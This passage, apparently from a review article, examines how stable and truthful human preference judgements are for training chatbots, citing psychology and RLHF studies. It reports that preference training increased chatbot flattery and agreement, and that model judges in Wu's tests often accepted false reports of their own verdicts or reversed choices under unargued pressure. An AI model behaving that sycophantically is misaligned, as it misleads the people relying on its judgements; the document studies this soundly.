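Pooled training succeeded, which suggests that some of the group's preferences lasted for two years. Individual training could have added little even if each person's preferences were stable. Participants may mostly have wanted the same things, or six or so conversations may have been too few to learn what made each person different. The researchers also suggest that people's prompts may already reveal much of what they want. Someone who asks about the same topics in the same style as before may get a suitable answer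 from a chatbot trained on everyone.

The small gain also does not prove that individual preferences lasted. The adjusted chatbot had extra parameters and a slightly different training method, which might have helped regardless of what the codes contained. Giving some participants a chatbot adjusted to somebody else would test this. Measuring stability directly would also have required showing people the same responses again, but participants in 2025 wrote new prompts and saw new responses.

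Training also lengthened the chatbots' first responses, from an average of 306 characters to about 355. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a response by 1.57. When the researchers adjusted for length, pooled training lost much of its advantage, but the individually adjusted chatbot kept a clear lead over the original. The chatbot that received a description of the person gave the shortest answers, which explains much of its poor result.

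An AI model rated the conversations for other traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Training raised flattery and excessive agreement by 0.5 points, attempts to act like a friend by 0.6, and specificity by about 0.5. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length, and specificity had the strongest association. These associations don't prove that flattery caused the higher ratings.

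A stable preference could produce this result as easily as an unstable one. If people reliably enjoy agreement in a short conversation, more consistent annotators would only teach a chatbot to flatter more reliably. Participants rated each conversation immediately after it ended, so the study can't show whether they would still want a flattering chatbot after using it for months.

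## Can better questions yield steadier preferences or truer reasons?

Asking annotators to explain why they chose a response can change their choice. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than did students who only rated the jams. According to JoVE's summary of the experiment, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the researchers thought that analysing reasons had drawn attention to noticeable but irrelevant features. For example, a student might find a jam's lumps easier to describe than its flavour, and so give it a lower rating because of the lumps.

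In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every course on every attribute. Both exercises moved their choices away from expert opinion.

A preference can be stable even if experts disagree with it, since someone with an unusual taste in jam may keep it for life. But Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, reported that too much thinking also made preferences less consistent. According to Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), analysing reasons is most likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a contrary reason happens to come to mind. The first condition applies to an annotator comparing two answers about an unfamiliar topic.

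Wilson and colleagues accept that a changed attitude may be better informed and less impulsive. In their experiment, though, people who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied with it three weeks later than people who hadn't.

This research belongs to a field with a poor replication record. Dewey's *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious* reviews a 2023 book in which Ben Newell and David Shanks argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions fails to replicate. This general criticism is not a failed replication of the jam experiment, but that experiment's 49 students are too few to show how large the effect is. A changed rating also does not prove that people were unaware of their original reasons, because being asked for reasons may have brought new considerations to mind.

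Developers can keep an explanation from changing a choice by recording the choice first. But annotators who know they will have to explain their next choice may start picking whatever is easiest to defend. A developer could test for this by asking a random half of the annotators for explanations and comparing the two halves' choices. Wu recommends, among other remedies, making annotators state their criteria before they choose. Wu didn't test this remedy, which resembles the exercise that changed the students' opinions of jam.

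### Repeats, ties and strength of preference

Repeating a sample of comparisons shows how steady people's preferences are, though it doesn't make them steadier. Suppose a developer repeats 500 comparisons and annotators give the same answer 76% of the time. The margin of error is about four percentage points. If 50 annotators share the work, each repeats only ten comparisons, and the margin for a single annotator is about 26 points. A small sample of repeats can therefore show how reliable a group is, but not which of its members are unreliable. Swapping the positions of the responses in half the repeats would also help separate the effect of order from ordinary variation.

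Annotators who have no preference can say so if the form lets them. "No preference" is usually recorded as half a win for each response, which pulls the two scores together during training. If people without a preference picked at random, their choices would have the same effect on average, but with more noise. Offering a "no preference" option is more valuable if they would otherwise pick the response on the left or the longer one, because those choices would look like a real preference.

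"No preference" and "can't tell" should be separate answers, because someone who doesn't understand two responses hasn't judged them equally good. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the researchers counted "no preference" as a tie and left "can't tell" out of the data. Ties are still difficult, because annotators have to decide how small a difference is too small to matter.

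Recording the strength of a preference helps to identify the close calls on which people are least consistent. Repeated comparisons can then help a developer decide how much more "much better" should count than "slightly better". In the three-day retest of ChatGPT users, people favoured the same answer again after 74% of "much better" judgements and 59% of "slightly better" ones. If all pairs with the same rating had the same score gap, that gap would be about 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better" under the Bradley–Terry model. The retest included only ten people, too few to settle these numbers, but a developer could repeat the calculation with a larger sample.

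### Asking about features

Annotators can also judge a specific feature instead of the whole response. In PRISM, for instance, participants' requests for shorter answers predicted their scores better than their broad priorities did.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of feedback for training simulated robots and vehicles: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions. Across ten tasks, the two kinds of feedback that used descriptions generally produced the best results, though demonstrations worked better for a swimming robot.

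No people took part in the experiment. The researchers calculated each description by averaging the true rewards over a group of similar situations, so the results show how useful such judgements would be if people could make them accurately. Wilson and Schooler's course experiment is a reason for caution, because rating every attribute of every option made students' choices worse by the experts' standard. A short question about one visible feature, asked after the choice, seems safer than a long checklist before it.

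### Training people to fit the model

Developers usually adjust the model to fit people's choices, but *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes attempts to make people's choices fit the model. The researchers used a driving game like the one in the earlier test of the regret model, and again taught participants what each event was worth. They wanted some participants to judge pairs of short routes by reward and others by regret, the shortfall from the best possible driving.

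The researchers tried three methods. They showed one group of participants the reward or regret of each route on the screen, without telling them to use it. They taught another group to calculate it, with practice and feedback. For a third group, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judging by reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret.

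| Method | People in each group | Did choices fit reward better? | Did choices fit regret better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear change |

People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating in the second game, so the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, because people tend to judge by regret without training.

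Wording can have effects that its designers don't intend. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could have a bad result. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points earned along the route and where the vehicle ended up. The clearest effect was that choices fit regret better, which a different question was meant to achieve.

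### Measuring a preference or producing one

The researchers say that they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing what people valued. The game gives this claim some support because participants knew the value of each event, so the researchers could check whether a vehicle trained on their choices drove well by those values. Most of the methods led to good driving more often than the neutral question did. In those cases, the changes seem to have improved the measurement of values that stayed the same.

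However, choices can fit a model better without becoming more informative. After people learned to judge by reward, their choices matched the reward model much more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the right rewards from that kind of judgement.

Annotators who compare chatbot responses aren't given a table of values. If a developer trains them to reward good decisions and their choices become more consistent, the training may have helped them express an existing preference more clearly, or it may have taught them a rule. People who chose between bets and then priced them answered both questions consistently, but their choices conflicted with their prices. Changing the question annotators are asked could likewise replace one consistent answer with another.

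A developer could check whether training changed more than how annotators answer by asking them the neutral question again later. If they chose as they did before the training, it probably taught them a way of answering. If their choices had changed for good, the training might have changed their preferences or helped them discover what they wanted, and the choices alone wouldn't show which. The distinction hardly matters for annotators whose job is to extend the designers' judgement, because they are supposed to follow a rule, but it matters much more if the developer wants to know what the public thinks.

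### Explanations as training data

Explanations can help a reward model even if they don't make people's choices steadier. Suppose a robot can lift a large red box or a small blue one, and a person prefers that it lift the large one. If the larger box is always red in the training data, a reward model can't learn from choices alone whether size or colour matters. The explanation "because it picks up the large box" shows that size matters.

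Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built this idea into training. They represent each robot's behaviour and each reason as a list of numbers, then split the reward into two parts:

reward = part in line with the reason + remainder

Training makes the first part predict the person's choice. One version also pushes the remainders of the two options closer to equal. In the boxes example, size differences would then have to explain the choice, and colour differences would lose their influence.

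In simulated tests, the preferred robot always handled the larger of two cubes. The researchers then swapped the cubes' colours. When they trained on two tasks together, an ordinary reward model ordered 60% of pairs correctly for picking up the cube, while the version that used reasons ordered 82% correctly. For placing the cube, the figures were 82% and 94%. Adding the reasons as an extra training signal, without splitting the reward, made almost no difference. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the new method still ordered 78% of the picking pairs correctly. It did slightly worse than the ordinary model at pulling the cube when the researchers trained on four tasks.

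These reasons were guaranteed to be true because the researchers' software chose the larger cube and recorded "the cube is larger" as the explanation. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be unreliable. Suppose an annotator picks a padded answer because it is long, but says that it is more accurate. A reward model that trusts this explanation could learn that padding makes an answer accurate, which would strengthen the mistake that reasons were supposed to prevent.

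### Useful explanations that may not be true

Explanations from people are expensive to collect, so some researchers have language models write them. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports that adding machine-written explanations to preference data improved performance and reduced the amount of data needed.

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind people's ratings of stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot answers. They had a language model reason about each item and rate it, up to 16 times. For each item, they kept the first piece of reasoning that ended in the same rating the person gave. They then used the reasoning they had kept to train a smaller model to rate items itself.

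On average, agreement between the smaller model's ranking of items and people's rose from 0.197 before training to 0.281 after it, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. A model trained on the ratings alone scored 0.191. However, agreement about how engaging stories were fell from 0.275 to 0.048.

Matching a person's rating is weak evidence of matching their reasoning. On a five-point scale, a model that picked ratings at random would match the person at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time. The model trained on ratings alone also had to answer without reasoning first, so some of the gain may come from letting a model think before it answers, whatever the content of the reasoning. Training on reasoning taken from other items, or on reasoning that led to the wrong rating, would help test this.

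The researchers also used the reconstructed reasoning to write clearer rating instructions. With these instructions, four larger models' average agreement with people rose from 0.316 to 0.361. On three tasks, the researchers tried explanations that a model had written after seeing the human rating. These also helped, and on one task they improved the ranking slightly more than the original reasoning did. An explanation invented to fit a known answer can evidently be useful. Zhang and colleagues did not study whether the reasoning was true.

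If adding explanations to the training data improves predictions over training on choices alone, the explanations therefore contain something useful for prediction. They may describe features that matter to most people, or clarify a vague question, without describing what moved a particular annotator. Being able to recognise a person's explanations doesn't show that they are accurate either. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), software tried to identify which of four annotators had labelled and explained an item. It was right 57% of the time from a single item and 96% of the time from groups of 50. People evidently have lasting habits of labelling and explaining, but the explanations they habitually give can still be wrong about why they chose a label.

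To test whether an explanation is true, a researcher has to separate the stated reason from other possible reasons. If an annotator says they chose an answer for its accuracy, but its length might also explain the choice, the researcher could offer some pairs in which the shorter answer is more accurate and others in which the answers are equally accurate but differ in length. Someone who chose for accuracy should pick the more accurate answer in the first set and show no consistent preference for longer or shorter answers in the second.

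### Preferences that people can edit

Another approach is to put what a model has inferred into words and let people correct it. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense those reasons into ten criteria. For films, these included emotional depth, action and humour. A simple preference model then learned from 20 choices how much each person cared about each criterion.

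Some participants made only these choices. Others also saw three statements after each choice, describing what the model would infer from it. In one version they could keep or delete each statement, and in another they could change it, for instance from "like" to "indifferent". About 450 people took part in each of two experiments, one on moral dilemmas and one on films. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model correctly predicted a person's other choices.

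| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the named criteria instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Letting people keep or delete statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Letting people change statements | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows show gains beyond those from the named criteria. Ten random criteria are easy to beat, but the named ones also did at least as well as ten statistical dimensions chosen to capture as much of the variation between options as possible. So making the model readable didn't make it less accurate. People's corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few of their choices.

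The film experiment also gives a reason not to rely on people's approval of a description of their tastes. Letting participants keep or delete statements didn't improve predictions, but they still preferred the resulting description and thought its predictions were better. They may have recognised statements they had just approved. People can also endorse an attractive description of themselves that doesn't match what they watch.

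Editing might still be worthwhile when it doesn't improve predictions, because people may want a system to follow the tastes they endorse rather than every habit in their choices. A developer who wants this should describe the result as a stated preference, since it no longer explains why the person chose as they did.

### Models as judges

Some developers use language models instead of people to compare responses. A model will usually repeat its verdict when its random variation is turned off, but that is no evidence that people have a stable preference. Wu tested whether 15 models would also keep their verdicts when someone misreported those verdicts.

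Each of the 15 models compared 200 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset and explained its choices. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on choosing the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

The models still had access to their original explanations, so they might have been checking the text instead of reconsidering the responses. Wu repeated the test with only the choice in the first message. Four models accepted the false report significantly more often. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But six models almost always detected the error in both tests, and one did better without its explanation.

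In a separate test, Wu correctly reported the model's choice, but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Wu gave no argument. Among the 13 models with usable results, the typical one changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A coding error made the results for the other two models unusable.

Wu reports that models accepted false reports more often when their original preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label. A model can confidently disagree with an annotator, so the result doesn't show that uncertainty made the models easier to mislead.

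We also can't use the figures to rank models against people, because Wu's human participants saw only the swapped response when they had to explain their choice, while the models still had access to both responses and their own earlier answer. In routine use, a model judge gives one verdict and nobody argues with it, so pressure matters mainly where judges debate or users can challenge a score. All 15 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of them. Developers would need to repeat the tests to get percentages for the judge they use now.

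Models can sometimes give true reasons for their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had five randomly generated decision weights, but the models saw only examples of the characters' choices.

When the researchers asked the two models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights estimated from their choices. The original models, without this training, scored close to zero, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

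This tests whether a model's reasons are true, because the researchers could compare them with its choices. But the test was easy in one respect, because the questions named every attribute, as in the studies of people choosing homes. A model judge that can report how much weight it gives a flat's ceiling height may still not report that it favours whichever response comes first.
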